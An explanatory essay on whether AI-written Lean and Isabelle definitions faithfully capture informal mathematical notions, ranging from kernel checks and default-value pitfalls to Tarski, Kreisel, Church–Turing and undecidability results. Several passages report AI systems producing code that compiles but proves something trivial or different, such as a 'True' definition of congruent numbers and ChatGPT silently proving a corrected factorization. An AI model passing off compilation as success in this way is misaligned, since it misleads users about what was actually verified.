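# Formal exactness and faithfulness in machine-written definitions

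## What a proof assistant checks in a definition

A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks definitions, statements and proofs written in a formal language. Two of the best known are Lean, which began at Microsoft in the early 2010s, and the older Isabelle. Lean's users have built Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems, and most new work in Lean starts from it. Code compiles when the proof assistant accepts it as well formed and has checked every proof supplied with it. Mathematicians and AI developers value this checking because the result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof.

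Before Lean can check any mathematics, someone has to write it in Lean's language. People used to do this by hand, but AI systems now do much of it. Researchers call the translation of informal mathematics or argument into a formal language by an AI system autoformalization. It starts from an informal notion, which is the concept as people understand and use it before anyone writes it formally. The translation is faithful if the formal text has the same meaning as the informal notion or statement. Lean cannot test for faithfulness because it receives only the formal text. *Validating a Lean Proof*, the section of the Lean Language Reference on how far to trust a checked proof, therefore distinguishes the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means.

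### Definitions, statements and proofs

Here are a definition and a theorem in Lean, adapted from an example in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for programmers who want to write their own checker:

```
def plusOne : Nat → Nat := fun k => k + 1

theorem plusOne_twice (k : Nat) : plusOne (plusOne k) = k + 2 := rfl
```

The definition has a name (`plusOne`), a type (`Nat → Nat`, a function from natural numbers to natural numbers) and a value (the function that adds 1 to its input). The theorem has the same three parts. Its type is the statement that applying `plusOne` twice to `k` gives `k + 2` for every `k`. Its value is the proof, `rfl`, which works because both sides compute to the same thing. In Lean, a statement is a kind of type, and proving it means supplying a member of that type.

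Lean's kernel is a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of the logic. Most users never write these detailed proofs themselves. They call tactics, programs that search for a proof and write it out, and the kernel checks the result from scratch. The Lean Language Reference points out that a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system.

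For every declaration, the kernel first checks that no earlier declaration has the same name, that the stated type really is a type, and that the type contains no dangling variables. For a definition, it then works out the type of the value and compares it with the type the user stated. The value of `plusOne` takes natural numbers to natural numbers, which matches its stated type. For a theorem, the kernel makes the same comparison. The type of a proof is the statement it proves, so the comparison shows whether the user has proved what they claimed.

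So a proof gets a much more demanding check than a statement or a definition. The kernel confirms that a statement is a proposition, something that can be true or false, and that a definition produces the right kind of object. If the definition introduces a property of numbers, the kernel confirms that putting in a number yields a proposition, but it does not check which one.

### Why a definition cannot cause a contradiction

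An ordinary definition only abbreviates. Replacing `plusOne` with its body throughout a proof gives a longer proof of the same thing without the new name. If someone derived a contradiction using `plusOne`, the same replacement would give a contradiction that never mentions it, so the system would have been inconsistent before the definition was added. Logicians call this kind of extension conservative.

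The argument requires the replacement to end, which it won't if the body contains the name being defined. Defining a proposition P as "not P" would immediately create a contradiction. Lean rejects a circular definition such as `def y : Nat := y` unless the user marks it as unsafe, and it does not allow unsafe declarations in proofs. Users introduce new kinds of object, such as lists or trees, by specifying the ways to build them. These specifications are not abbreviations, and the kernel applies a further set of checks to each one.

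An axiom is different. It has a name and a type but no value, so the kernel has nothing to compare and admits it after the routine checks. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* shows how little it takes to wreck the system:

```
axiom false_is_true : False

theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

The axiom postulates a proof of `False`, a proposition that has no proof, so anything follows from it, including 2 = 5. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest, but it records which axioms each proof depends on, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: equivalent propositions are equal, one may choose an element from any non-empty type, and related elements become equal when grouped into classes. If a proof is left unfinished with the placeholder `sorry`, the list shows a further axiom. A reader can therefore quickly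 find any bad axioms a proof depends on, but Lean has no such list for bad definitions.

A definition can also be consistent but apply to nothing, or to everything. The main theorem of *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) concerns a family of curved spaces called positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds. AI agents wrote a partial formalization of it in about 240,000 lines of Lean, with around 500 definitions that Mathlib did not supply. If no space could satisfy all the conditions in those definitions, the theorem would be vacuous, meaning that it could be proved only because a definition or hypothesis was empty or trivial. Constructing one example in Lean would rule this out. The mathematicians put this near the top of their list of further work but have not yet done it.

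The same project shows a related way for a theorem to be vacuous. It takes up to 17 results from the published literature as hypotheses without proving them in Lean. If the Lean version of one of these is false, nobody can prove it, and the theorem again applies to nothing. At an earlier stage there were 48 such results, and an AI agent that spent several hours looking for errors in them found two that were wrong even though both had compiled. One was a correct translation of a false claim in the literature, and the other did not match its source.

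### Four definitions of a congruent number

One example is the congruent number, a positive integer that is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all rational numbers. The triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has area 6, so 6 is congruent. Less obviously, 5 is also congruent, because the right triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6 has area 5.

The four candidate definitions below are written in Lean, where `ℕ` means the natural numbers (including 0), `ℚ` means the rationals, `∃` means "there exist" and `∧` means "and". The letters `a` and `b` are the two shorter sides and `c` is the longest, so the equation `a * b = 2 * n` fixes the area at `n`.

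```
def D1 (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  0 < n ∧ ∃ a b c : ℚ, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧
    a^2 + b^2 = c^2 ∧ a * b = 2 * n

def D2 (n : ℕ) : Prop := True

def D3 (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  0 < n ∧ ∃ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧
    a^2 + b^2 = c^2 ∧ a * b = 2 * n

def D4 (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ a b c : ℚ, a^2 + b^2 = c^2 ∧ a * b = 2 * n
```

All four definitions compile, but only D1 is correct. The kernel checks only that the body of each is a proposition for every natural number `n`.

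D2 makes every number congruent, because its body is the proposition `True` for every `n`. Porto (2026) reports in *Beyond Correctness* that an AI system produced exactly this definition of a congruent number.

D3 differs from the correct version by one character, `ℕ` in place of `ℚ`, which restricts the sides to whole numbers. That excludes 5, because the area of a whole-number right triangle is always a multiple of 6. A square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 3, so if neither short side were a multiple of 3, the sum of their squares would leave remainder 2 and could not be a square. So 3 divides `a * b`. The short sides cannot both be odd, since the sum of two odd squares leaves remainder 2 on division by 4, which no square does. If both are even, 4 divides `a * b`. If only one is even, its square is the difference of two odd squares, which is a multiple of 8, so the side must be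 a multiple of 4. Since 3 and 4 both divide `a * b`, so does 12, and the area, which is half of `a * b`, is a multiple of 6.

This argument can be formalized in Lean, and the kernel will accept the resulting theorem that 5 does not satisfy D3. If the author had named the property `Congruent` instead of `D3`, the file would contain a checked theorem that reads "5 is not a congruent number". The logic would still be correct, because the theorem is true of the property as defined. The only mistake would be the name, which would lead readers to expect a different property.

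D4 doesn't require the number or the sides to be positive, so it admits 0 as the area of a "triangle" whose sides are all 0. It is correct for positive numbers, because if `a * b` is positive, then `a` and `b` have the same sign and neither is 0, so dropping any minus signs gives a genuine triangle. D4 therefore differs from the correct definition only at 0, and requiring either `n` or the sides to be positive would fix it. The error is easy to miss but can matter a great deal, because a theorem that begins "there is a congruent number such that" may have a one-line proof that uses 0. All four candidates agree that 6 is congruent, so the textbook example would not tell them apart.

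### Default values

Some definitions are unfaithful because of a library convention, not a plainly missing condition. A function in Lean must return something for every input of its type, so subtraction on the natural numbers needs a value for 3 − 5, and division needs one for 1/0. The library supplies a default value where the informal operation is undefined. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes several of these conventions in its instructions for auditing Lean statements. On the natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0. Division on whole numbers rounds down, so 7/2 is 3. Division by zero gives 0, and the integral of a function that has no integral is also 0.

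Setting 1/0 = 0 does not lead to a contradiction. Multiplying both sides by 0 does not prove that 1 = 0, because the rule that would cancel the division requires a non-zero divisor. The convention is convenient because users can write a quotient without attaching a proof each time that the denominator is non-zero.

The cost is that errors become silent. On paper, an undefined expression makes a reader stop, and by custom it also restricts the claim, since anyone who writes 2n/a has tacitly assumed that a is not 0. Suppose that a mathematician wants a shorter definition of a congruent number and notices that the second side must equal 2n/a. The obvious formula is this:

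```
∃ a c : ℚ, a^2 + (2 * n / a)^2 = c^2
```

On paper the formula is right for every positive `n`. In Lean it holds for every `n`, because `a = 0` and `c = 0` always satisfy it, since `2 * n / 0` is 0 and the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0. The definition is therefore equivalent to D2. The code still compiles, and a prover looking for the easiest proof that 157 is congruent will find `a = 0` long before it finds the sides of a triangle.

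*Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes a Lean statement that an AI agent wrote about a group of matrices. Every element of a group must have an inverse, and this requirement was implicit in the informal text but missing from the Lean version. Mathlib gives a matrix without an inverse the default inverse 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix met every hypothesis, even though it lacks the identity matrix that any such group must contain. The statement compiled, but most of the human reviewers rejected it.

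Lean writes matrix inverses and natural-number subtraction with the same symbols as the textbook, so a reader who knows only the mathematics has no cue that the symbols mean something slightly different. A Lean specialist would watch for these operations, and one could say that the agent should have known the library better.

### Flaws in the kernel are a separate problem

Everything so far assumes that the kernel works correctly. In July 2026, a flaw in Lean's kernel let it accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. This old open problem says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the problem. Lean's developers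 had a fix within an hour, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the repaired version the same day.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes an account of the episode published by Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean. De Moura attributed the bug to an error in the implementation, not a hole in the theory behind it. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of a different error that nanoda's developers had by then fixed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for confidence in Lean, which is that several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. That still seems right, since the false proof needed two unrelated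 errors to get through, but anyone relying on the second checker has to keep both up to date.

A kernel flaw of this kind makes Lean certify an invalid proof, whereas with an unfaithful definition the proof is valid but the theorem is not about the intended concept. Patching the kernel or running five independent checkers would not fix D3, because the proof that 5 does not satisfy it is valid. The strictest procedure in Lean's manual uses a tool called comparator, which rebuilds a suspect proof in isolation and confirms that it proves the statement in a file the user wrote beforehand. The Lean Language Reference notes that this procedure still assumes the file contains no human error or misleading presentation. *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that a minimal checker does not protect against sound declarations written to fool a human reader, for instance by changing a definition so deep in the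 file that no referee will look at it.

### Exactness and Carnap's other criteria

Before there were proof assistants, Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one, and set four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old concept that people can use it in most cases where they have used the old one. Its rules of use should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that it lets people state many general laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

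The kernel ensures only exactness. Once a definition compiles, explicit formal rules fix what it applies to, even if nobody has a method for working out the answer in a given case. D1 to D4 are equally exact. D2 would rank first on simplicity. The kernel can certify the theorems that people prove about a concept, which are the evidence that the concept is fruitful, but it does not assess whether those theorems are worth having. D3 has plenty of true theorems, since whole-number right triangles are a respectable subject in their own right.

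The remaining requirement, similarity, is close to faithfulness but looser. Carnap did not want the new concept to match the old one everywhere. His example was the word "fish", which once covered whales in ordinary speech. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that supports more general statements about the remaining animals, so excluding whales was an improvement. A mismatch in the definition of congruent numbers can't be defended this way, because mathematicians had fixed the notion exactly before anyone typed it into Lean. A definition that excludes 5 is mistaken. When the original notion is vague, a mismatch between the formal version and ordinary use might be an error or an intended improvement, and someone has to decide which.

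## Whether a definition's fit to an informal notion can be proved

For truth, logical validity and computability, logicians have argued in general, rather than case by case, that a formal definition applies to exactly the things the informal notion applies to. Each argument contains a mathematical proof but also needs at least one claim about the informal notion that readers have to accept on other grounds.

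### Tarski's test for a definition of truth

In the 1930s, the Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define "true sentence" for formal languages. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944), he required such a definition to be formally correct and materially adequate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, a formally correct definition should have the form "for all x, x is true if and only if ...", and the word "true" should not appear after "if and only if". Lean's rejection of circular definitions serves much the same purpose.

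Material adequacy is about faithfulness. Tarski wanted his definition of truth to "catch hold of the actual meaning of an old notion" rather than invent a new notion under an old word. Aristotle had that old notion in mind when he wrote that to say of what is that it is, is true.

A definition of truth is materially adequate if it picks out exactly the sentences people would intuitively call true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, proving this seems impossible at first. The proof seems to need a formal version of "intuitively true" to compare the definition with, but someone could then ask whether that version is adequate, and so on without end. Tarski avoided the regress by requiring the definition to have certain consequences instead. It must imply that the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and it must imply the matching equivalence for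 every other sentence of the language. He called each equivalence a partial definition, because it explains what the truth of one sentence consists in, and he called the whole requirement Convention T.

Lean can carry out this test for a small language. The sentences in the code below are equations between natural numbers, along with anything built from those equations using "not" and "and".

```
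inductive Sentence where
  | eq  (m n : ℕ)
  | not (s : Sentence)
  | and (s t : Sentence)

def IsTrue : Sentence → Prop
  | .eq m n  => m = n
  | .not s   => ¬ IsTrue s
  | .and s t => IsTrue s ∧ IsTrue t

example : IsTrue (.not (.eq 2 3)) ↔ ¬ (2 = 3) := Iff.rfl
```

The last line is the equivalence for one sentence. The left side means that the sentence "not 2 = 3", treated as an object, is true. The right side is the statement, in Lean's own language, that 2 is not equal to 3. If the author had typed `∨` ("or") instead of `∧` in the definition of `IsTrue`, the definition would still compile, but the equivalence for "2 = 2 and 2 = 3" would be false, so nobody could prove it. There was no comparable check on the four definitions of a congruent number.

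The test still relies on a person to look at the pattern and agree that these are the equivalences a definition of truth ought to imply. Lean can check any one of the infinitely many equivalences, but stating them all at once requires a function that turns each sentence into the proposition it expresses. `IsTrue` is supposed to be that function, so using it here would make the test circular.

Once people agree on that, the list determines which sentences a definition makes true. Take two definitions that both imply every equivalence. Both make "2 = 3" true exactly when 2 = 3, so they give the same result for that sentence, and the same reasoning works for any other. Tarski concluded that all adequate definitions apply to the same sentences. Corcoran and Weber point out in *Tarski's Convention T* that the convention also requires that only sentences be true. Without that condition, two definitions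 could imply the whole list and still differ on whether the number 7 is true.

Few notions are as easy to test this way as truth, for which each sentence supplies its own entry on the list. To test a definition of congruent numbers, someone would have to list whether each positive integer is congruent, and they could complete that list only by using a definition.

Tarski thought that his definition of truth largely matched everyday speech, but he did not claim to have proved it. He said that questionnaires would have to settle the matter, because deduction could not. He had heard of one group in which only 15% agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. He also refused to call his conception the right one. He thought that people who use one word for several notions should define each notion clearly and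 give it its own name.

Some mismatch with everyday speech is unavoidable. English speakers apply the word "true" to English sentences, including sentences about truth. Let s be the sentence "s is not true". The equivalence for s is that s is true if and only if s is not true, which is a contradiction. So no language can have ordinary logic, names for its own sentences and a truth predicate that satisfies every equivalence. Tarski avoided the contradiction by defining truth for one language in another, richer language, but people don't follow this restriction when they say "that's true" in conversation.

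### Squeezing an informal notion between two exact ones

In 1967, the logician Georg Kreisel used a different method to show that the formal definition of logical validity is faithful. It was part of what he called informal rigour, which means reflecting on an intuitive notion until one has premises that a proof can use. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) is about this approach.

A sentence is informally valid if it is true whatever it is about and whatever its non-logical words mean, as with "If someone admires everyone, then everyone has an admirer." Formally, a sentence is valid if it is true in every set-theoretic model, where a model is a set of objects together with a meaning for each non-logical word. Some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too large to be sets, so no model contains all their members. A sentence could therefore conceivably be true in every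 model but false when taken to be about all sets.

Restricting the size of models can lead to errors. If a logician defined validity as truth in every finite model, the definition would count this invalid sentence as valid: "If a relation is transitive and everything bears it to something, then something bears it to itself." The sentence is true in every finite model because a chain of related objects that never ends must return to an earlier object, which by transitivity bears the relation to itself. But it is false for "less than" on the natural numbers, since that relation is transitive and every number is less than some other, yet no number is less than itself.

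Kreisel showed that nothing similar happens with the set-theoretic definition, at least in first-order logic, whose quantifiers range over objects and not over properties of objects. *From foundations to applications* (2026) sets out the argument, which has three premises:

1. If a standard proof system derives a sentence, the sentence is informally valid.
2. If a sentence is informally valid, it is true in every set-theoretic model.
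3. If a sentence is true in every set-theoretic model, the proof system derives it.

The premises form a circle, so the same sentences are derivable, informally valid and true in every model. Kurt Gödel had proved the last premise, that sentences true in every model are derivable, in his completeness theorem of 1929. The other two are philosophical or conceptual. To accept that derivable sentences are informally valid, a reader checks that the proof system's axioms are valid and that its rules never lead from valid sentences to an invalid one. To accept that informally valid sentences are true in every model, the reader agrees that a model in which a sentence is false is a genuine counterexample to its validity. Both premises are much easier to accept than the claim, made without argument, that considering only sets does no harm.

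Lean can check the reasoning that connects the premises:

```
theorem squeeze {S : Type} (D Val V : S → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ x, D x → Val x)
    (h2 : ∀ x, Val x → V x)
    (h3 : ∀ x, V x → D x) :
    ∀ x, Val x ↔ V x :=
  fun x => ⟨h2 x, fun h => h1 x (h3 x h)⟩
```

Here `D` stands for derivability, `Val` for informal validity and `V` for truth in every model. A user could define `D` and `V` in Lean and replace the hypothesis `h3` with a proof of the completeness theorem. They could not replace `h1` and `h2` with proofs, because `Val` has no definition. If they defined it, a reader could ask whether that definition was faithful, which is the regress that Tarski had to avoid. Timothy Chow made a related point in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a 2016 exchange on a logicians' mailing list. He wrote that the mathematical part of a squeezing argument concerns only the precise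 stand-in for the informal concept, and that someone still has to affirm that the two are related.

Intuitionists do not accept that every sentence is either true or false, so they reject some axioms of the standard proof system and therefore Kreisel's claim that everything derivable is valid. Bezerra and Venturi (2021) argue in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* that arguments of this kind fail to single out one informal notion of validity. The Lean version shows why someone might think so, since `Val` can be any property that satisfies `h1` and `h2`. One person may understand validity as truth in every possible situation and another as truth under every replacement of the non-logical words. If both accept the premises, the argument shows that their notions agree on every first-order sentence, but not which notion the word "valid" expresses.

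The method also needs a theorem showing that the two exact notions coincide, and often there isn't one. Second-order logic, which allows quantification over properties, has no proof system that derives every sentence true in all second-order models, so a gap remains between the lower and upper bounds on informal validity. One sentence in the gap is true in every model if and only if the continuum hypothesis holds, which the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute.

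### Computability as the best case

Mathematicians agree more fully on the definition of computability than on almost any other formal definition of an informal notion. A function on the natural numbers is computable in the informal sense if a person could find any of its values by following fixed instructions, with unlimited time and paper and no need for insight. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives this informal notion as an example of one that people learn from rough explanations yet that seems to apply to a perfectly definite range of things. According to the Church–Turing thesis, that range consists of the functions that a Turing machine can compute.

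Alan Turing argued for this in 1936 by analysing what a person does when calculating. The person writes symbols in the squares of a ruled page and can tell only finitely many apart. They can see only a limited number of squares at once and have finitely many relevant states of mind. What they see and their state of mind determine the next step, which changes a small part of the page or moves their attention a short distance. Turing described a simple machine that works within the same limits and argued that it could reproduce any such calculation. Someone who doubts the thesis therefore has to say which limits a calculating person could exceed.

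The agreement between independent definitions is further evidence. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) mentions two besides Turing's: Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, which computes by substituting expressions into one another, and the general recursive functions, which came from work on systems of equations. Logicians have proved that all three define the same functions. They could still all leave out the same thing, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, because they began from quite different ideas.

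An earlier candidate for defining what a person can calculate was the primitive recursive functions, which are those one can program using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. They include addition, multiplication, powers and nearly every other function in ordinary arithmetic. But one can list all the primitive recursive definitions of functions of one number as f₀, f₁, f₂, ... and then define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. A person can calculate g(n) by finding the nth definition on the list, working out its value at n and adding 1. Yet g is not on the list, because it differs from each fₙ at n. The definition is therefore too narrow, like the definition of a congruent number that allowed only whole-number sides. The same argument fails for Turing machines because some never stop, which can leave fₙ(n) + 1 without a value.

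People still dispute whether the thesis can be proved. The usual view, found in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that one can make a strong case for it but can't prove it mathematically, whereas one can prove that a definition of truth is adequate. The traditional reason, according to *Proof of Church's Thesis* (Casares, 2012), is that mathematicians thought of calculability as a vague notion. Emil Post, who published a model much like Turing's in 1936, regarded the thesis as a natural law about the limits of human mathematical ability.

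Robin Gandy, Wilfried Sieg, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich have all taken the opposite view. They write down axioms for calculating procedures and prove that nothing satisfying the axioms can compute more than a Turing machine can. Gandy's axioms, from 1980, describe mechanical devices in which one part can affect only nearby parts in a single step. Sieg's describe a human calculator with the limits that Turing identified. Dershowitz and Gurevich's, from 2008, require a procedure to run step by step, treat its data the same way whatever their labels, examine only a bounded part of its data at each step, and start from plainly computable operations.

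These results are theorems that Lean could in principle check. The controversy over such proofs, which *Human-Effective Computability* notes, comes from the axioms. Someone has to claim that every procedure people would recognize as a calculation satisfies them, and that claim has the same status as the informal premises in Kreisel's argument. Smith's *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010) argues that the thesis can, in a sense, be proved informally, but admits that this is the minority view. The disagreement is partly about whether an argument with premises like these counts as a "proof".

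How much the premises assume matters more. Casares derives the thesis from the assumption that human calculating ability is that of a universal Turing machine with a finite tape. A sceptic would have no reason to grant this, since it is nearly the thesis itself. Turing's limits on what a person can see at a glance do not refer to machines, and a sceptic might well accept them before knowing what they imply.

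A correct account of which functions are computable may still not explain what computability is. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but argues that using Turing machines to analyse the concept is circular. The machines work on symbols, so computing with numbers requires a rule for which symbols stand for which numbers. If the numeral for n carried a star exactly when the nth computer program eventually stops, a machine could decide which programs stop just by looking for the star. No Turing machine can do this in ordinary notation. Allowing only notations that people can compute would exclude this one, but that restriction uses the notion the analysis was meant to explain.

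### Notions that are still changing

The arguments about validity and computability assume that the informal notion already has a definite boundary. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue from the 1960s, examines the notion of a polyhedron, which did not have one. According to Leonhard Euler's formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces in any polyhedron is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Critics then produced solids that did not fit the formula. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many corners, edges and faces, which gives 4. A square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

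Lakatos's characters can't settle the matter by asking what "polyhedron" means. Some tighten the definition to exclude the hollow cube, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Others keep the hollow cube and restrict the theorem. Mathematicians eventually sorted surfaces by the number of holes through them, and Euler's 2 became the value for surfaces that can be stretched into a sphere. The definitions they now use came from their attempts to prove the formula.

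Lean would have accepted every character's definition, and nobody could have shown that any of them was unfaithful to existing usage, because that usage didn't determine whether the hollow cube was a polyhedron. A squeezing argument would have failed too. Everyone agrees that convex solids with flat faces are polyhedra and that every polyhedron has flat faces, but the hollow cube has flat faces and isn't convex, so no theorem can show that the two conditions are equivalent.

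Friedrich Waismann had described a related problem in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He argued that most empirical concepts have an open texture. Suppose someone carefully defines "cat" and then meets an animal that looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after it has plainly died. Past use of the word does not determine whether the animal is a cat. A more careful definition would not have solved the problem, because nobody can foresee every case. Waismann thought mathematical concepts were different, since a mathematician can define a triangle completely. That is true of a finished definition, but Lakatos's history suggests that mathematical notions can be just as open while people are still working them out.

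Even computability may have been open in this way. Stewart Shapiro argued in 2006 that the notion had no sharp boundary before the 1930s and that the work of Church, Turing and others helped to give it one. Gurevich's 2008 proof with Dershowitz covers the step-by-step procedures that people called algorithms in the 1930s. Computer scientists have since extended the word to new kinds of procedure, and in *Unconstrained Church-Turing thesis cannot possibly be true* (2019), Gurevich argues that a thesis about algorithms of every kind cannot be true.

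When a notion is still changing, a formal definition is partly a proposal about how to use the word from now on. Evidence about past use can count against a definition that gets the settled cases wrong. For the unsettled cases, people have to judge the definition by its fruitfulness, in Carnap's sense.

### An existence assumption that no algorithm can always check

A translator can get stuck even when every word has an exact meaning. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), which also reports mismatches between an OpenAI paper and its Lean code, gives an example. A textbook author has a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one, p(n, x₁, ..., xₖ). The author defines N as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, ..., xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, ..., xₖ, then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r +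 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is school algebra, but there may be no such number r. If the equation has a solution for every n, then N does not exist and neither does r. That happens when the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. Here is a Lean translation for this polynomial, adapted from the paper:

```
def p (n x₁ x₂ : ℤ) : ℤ := x₁ + x₂ - n

def B (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x₁ x₂ : ℕ, p n x₁ x₂ ≠ 0

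noncomputable def N : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | B n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (N + 1)

theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

`B n` means that the equation has no solution for `n`. `sInf` returns the least member of a set of natural numbers, or Mathlib's default value of 0 if the set is empty. No number satisfies `B`, so `N` is 0, `r` is 1 and the theorem is the true statement that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1. The code compiles, although no number fits the textbook's definition.

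Autoformalization systems commonly have an AI model revise its translation until Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that, on this example, such a system can stop as soon as the model tries `sInf`, even though there is no r to prove anything about. They saw the same weakness when they asked ChatGPT to put into Lean a proof that wrongly factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the successful compilation was no evidence for the original argument.

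Their theoretical result is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial on the list, whether N exists. It builds on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. By 1970, Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich had proved that no such procedure exists, because polynomial equations can encode computer programs. For any program, there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, ..., x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. For this polynomial, N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

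This is harder to decide than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program halts on a given input. Turing proved that no algorithm solves the halting problem. Someone with a device that answered every such question could look for N by asking about input 0, then 1, then 2. The search would find the first input on which the program runs forever, if there is one. Otherwise it would never end, and the person could never safely report that N does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using the device would work either, as long as the polynomials have at least nine unknowns besides n.

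The difficulty comes from the form of the question, which is whether there is an n such that, for all values of the unknowns, p is not 0. Logicians rank problems in the arithmetical hierarchy by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate. The question about N is on the second level. The paper adds further alternations to the definition of N to get a similar question on every higher level, and concludes from this that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem". The appendix explains that "any computational problem" means any problem on some finite level of its hierarchy. This is a weaker claim than the slogan suggests, because some problems are beyond all the finite levels.

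Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper, which is only a few weeks old, but its practical importance is open to question. The theorem shows that no translator can be right about every polynomial on the list, but it gives no estimate of how often a translator would be wrong about the definitions people actually write. Similarly, the undecidability of the halting problem does not stop programmers from proving that particular programs halt. Mathematicians sometimes mention objects that may not exist, such as the smallest odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors), but they nearly always say that their existence is an open question.

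The theorem also gives no reason to prefer human translators. The paper states its conclusion as a limit on AI, but the proof applies to any translator whose answers an algorithm could reproduce. If human mathematicians are computable in that sense, it applies to them too. Mathematicians can avoid the limit by saying that they don't know whether something exists, and the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from doing the same. The paper's definition of a trustworthy autoformalizer requires it always to either translate the text faithfully or report that the text cannot be translated, but the paper acknowledges that an AI translator will have to admit ignorance in many cases.

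A translator could also avoid the decision by writing the assumption into the theorem:

```
theorem square_if (m : ℕ) (h : IsLeast {n : ℕ | B n} m) :
    (1 / (m + 1 : ℚ) + 1)^2
      = (1 / (m + 1 : ℚ))^2 + 2 * (1 / (m + 1 : ℚ)) + 1 := by ring
```

This theorem is about any `m` that is the least number satisfying `B`, so the translator does not need to know whether one exists. If none does, the theorem is vacuous, but the reader can see the condition. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably still call it a mistranslation, because they hold that no translation Lean accepts can be faithful when r does not exist. They have a point, since the textbook spoke of r as an existing number and the conditional theorem does not.

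The translator could instead make existence part of the claim by writing "there is a least n satisfying `B`, and the identity holds for it". Bertrand Russell analysed phrases of the form "the so-and-so" this way in 1905. Lean accepts the new statement as well-formed for every polynomial, whether or not N exists. Proving it may be extremely hard, and for x₁ + x₂ − n it is impossible because the statement is false. But this moves the undecidable part of the problem from the translation to the proof, which makes the translation routine. The paper's result depends on counting a text as translated only when Lean has also accepted a proof.

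Which version is most faithful depends on whether the author meant to assert that N exists, took it for granted or never thought about it. No theorem about algorithms can settle that. A reader who sees either of the other versions can ask the author, but nothing in the version with `sInf` prompts the question. One polynomial in two unknowns is enough to show this danger, without relying on undecidability. Any translation that uses `sInf` should come with a proof that the set is not empty or a note that nobody has supplied one.

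## How often AI-written definitions miss the intended notion

Measuring faithfulness directly requires an expert to read every translation, which is slow and expensive. Most experiments therefore use a substitute, such as whether the proof assistant accepts the code, whether other AI models approve it, or whether later theorems can use it. How much their results show about faithfulness depends on how closely the substitute tracks it.

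### Definitions from Wikipedia and research papers

In *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs*, Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2025) collected 86 definitions from machine learning, 56 from Wikipedia and 30 from papers accepted at a leading conference. They chose this field because its concepts are fairly complicated and less likely to already be in a formal library, from which a model might have memorized them. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and two much smaller open language models, DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama 3-8B, to write the definitions in Isabelle.

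A translation counted as a success if Isabelle accepted it, so the results measure how often the code compiled, not how often it was faithful. Excluding ten Wikipedia definitions used to develop the methods, Isabelle accepted 5 of GPT-4o's 46 translations from Wikipedia and 4 of its 30 from papers. DeepSeekMath did equally well, and Llama had no successes. GPT-4o had a 25% success rate on a standard set of competition problems, which mostly involve simpler objects such as whole numbers and fractions.

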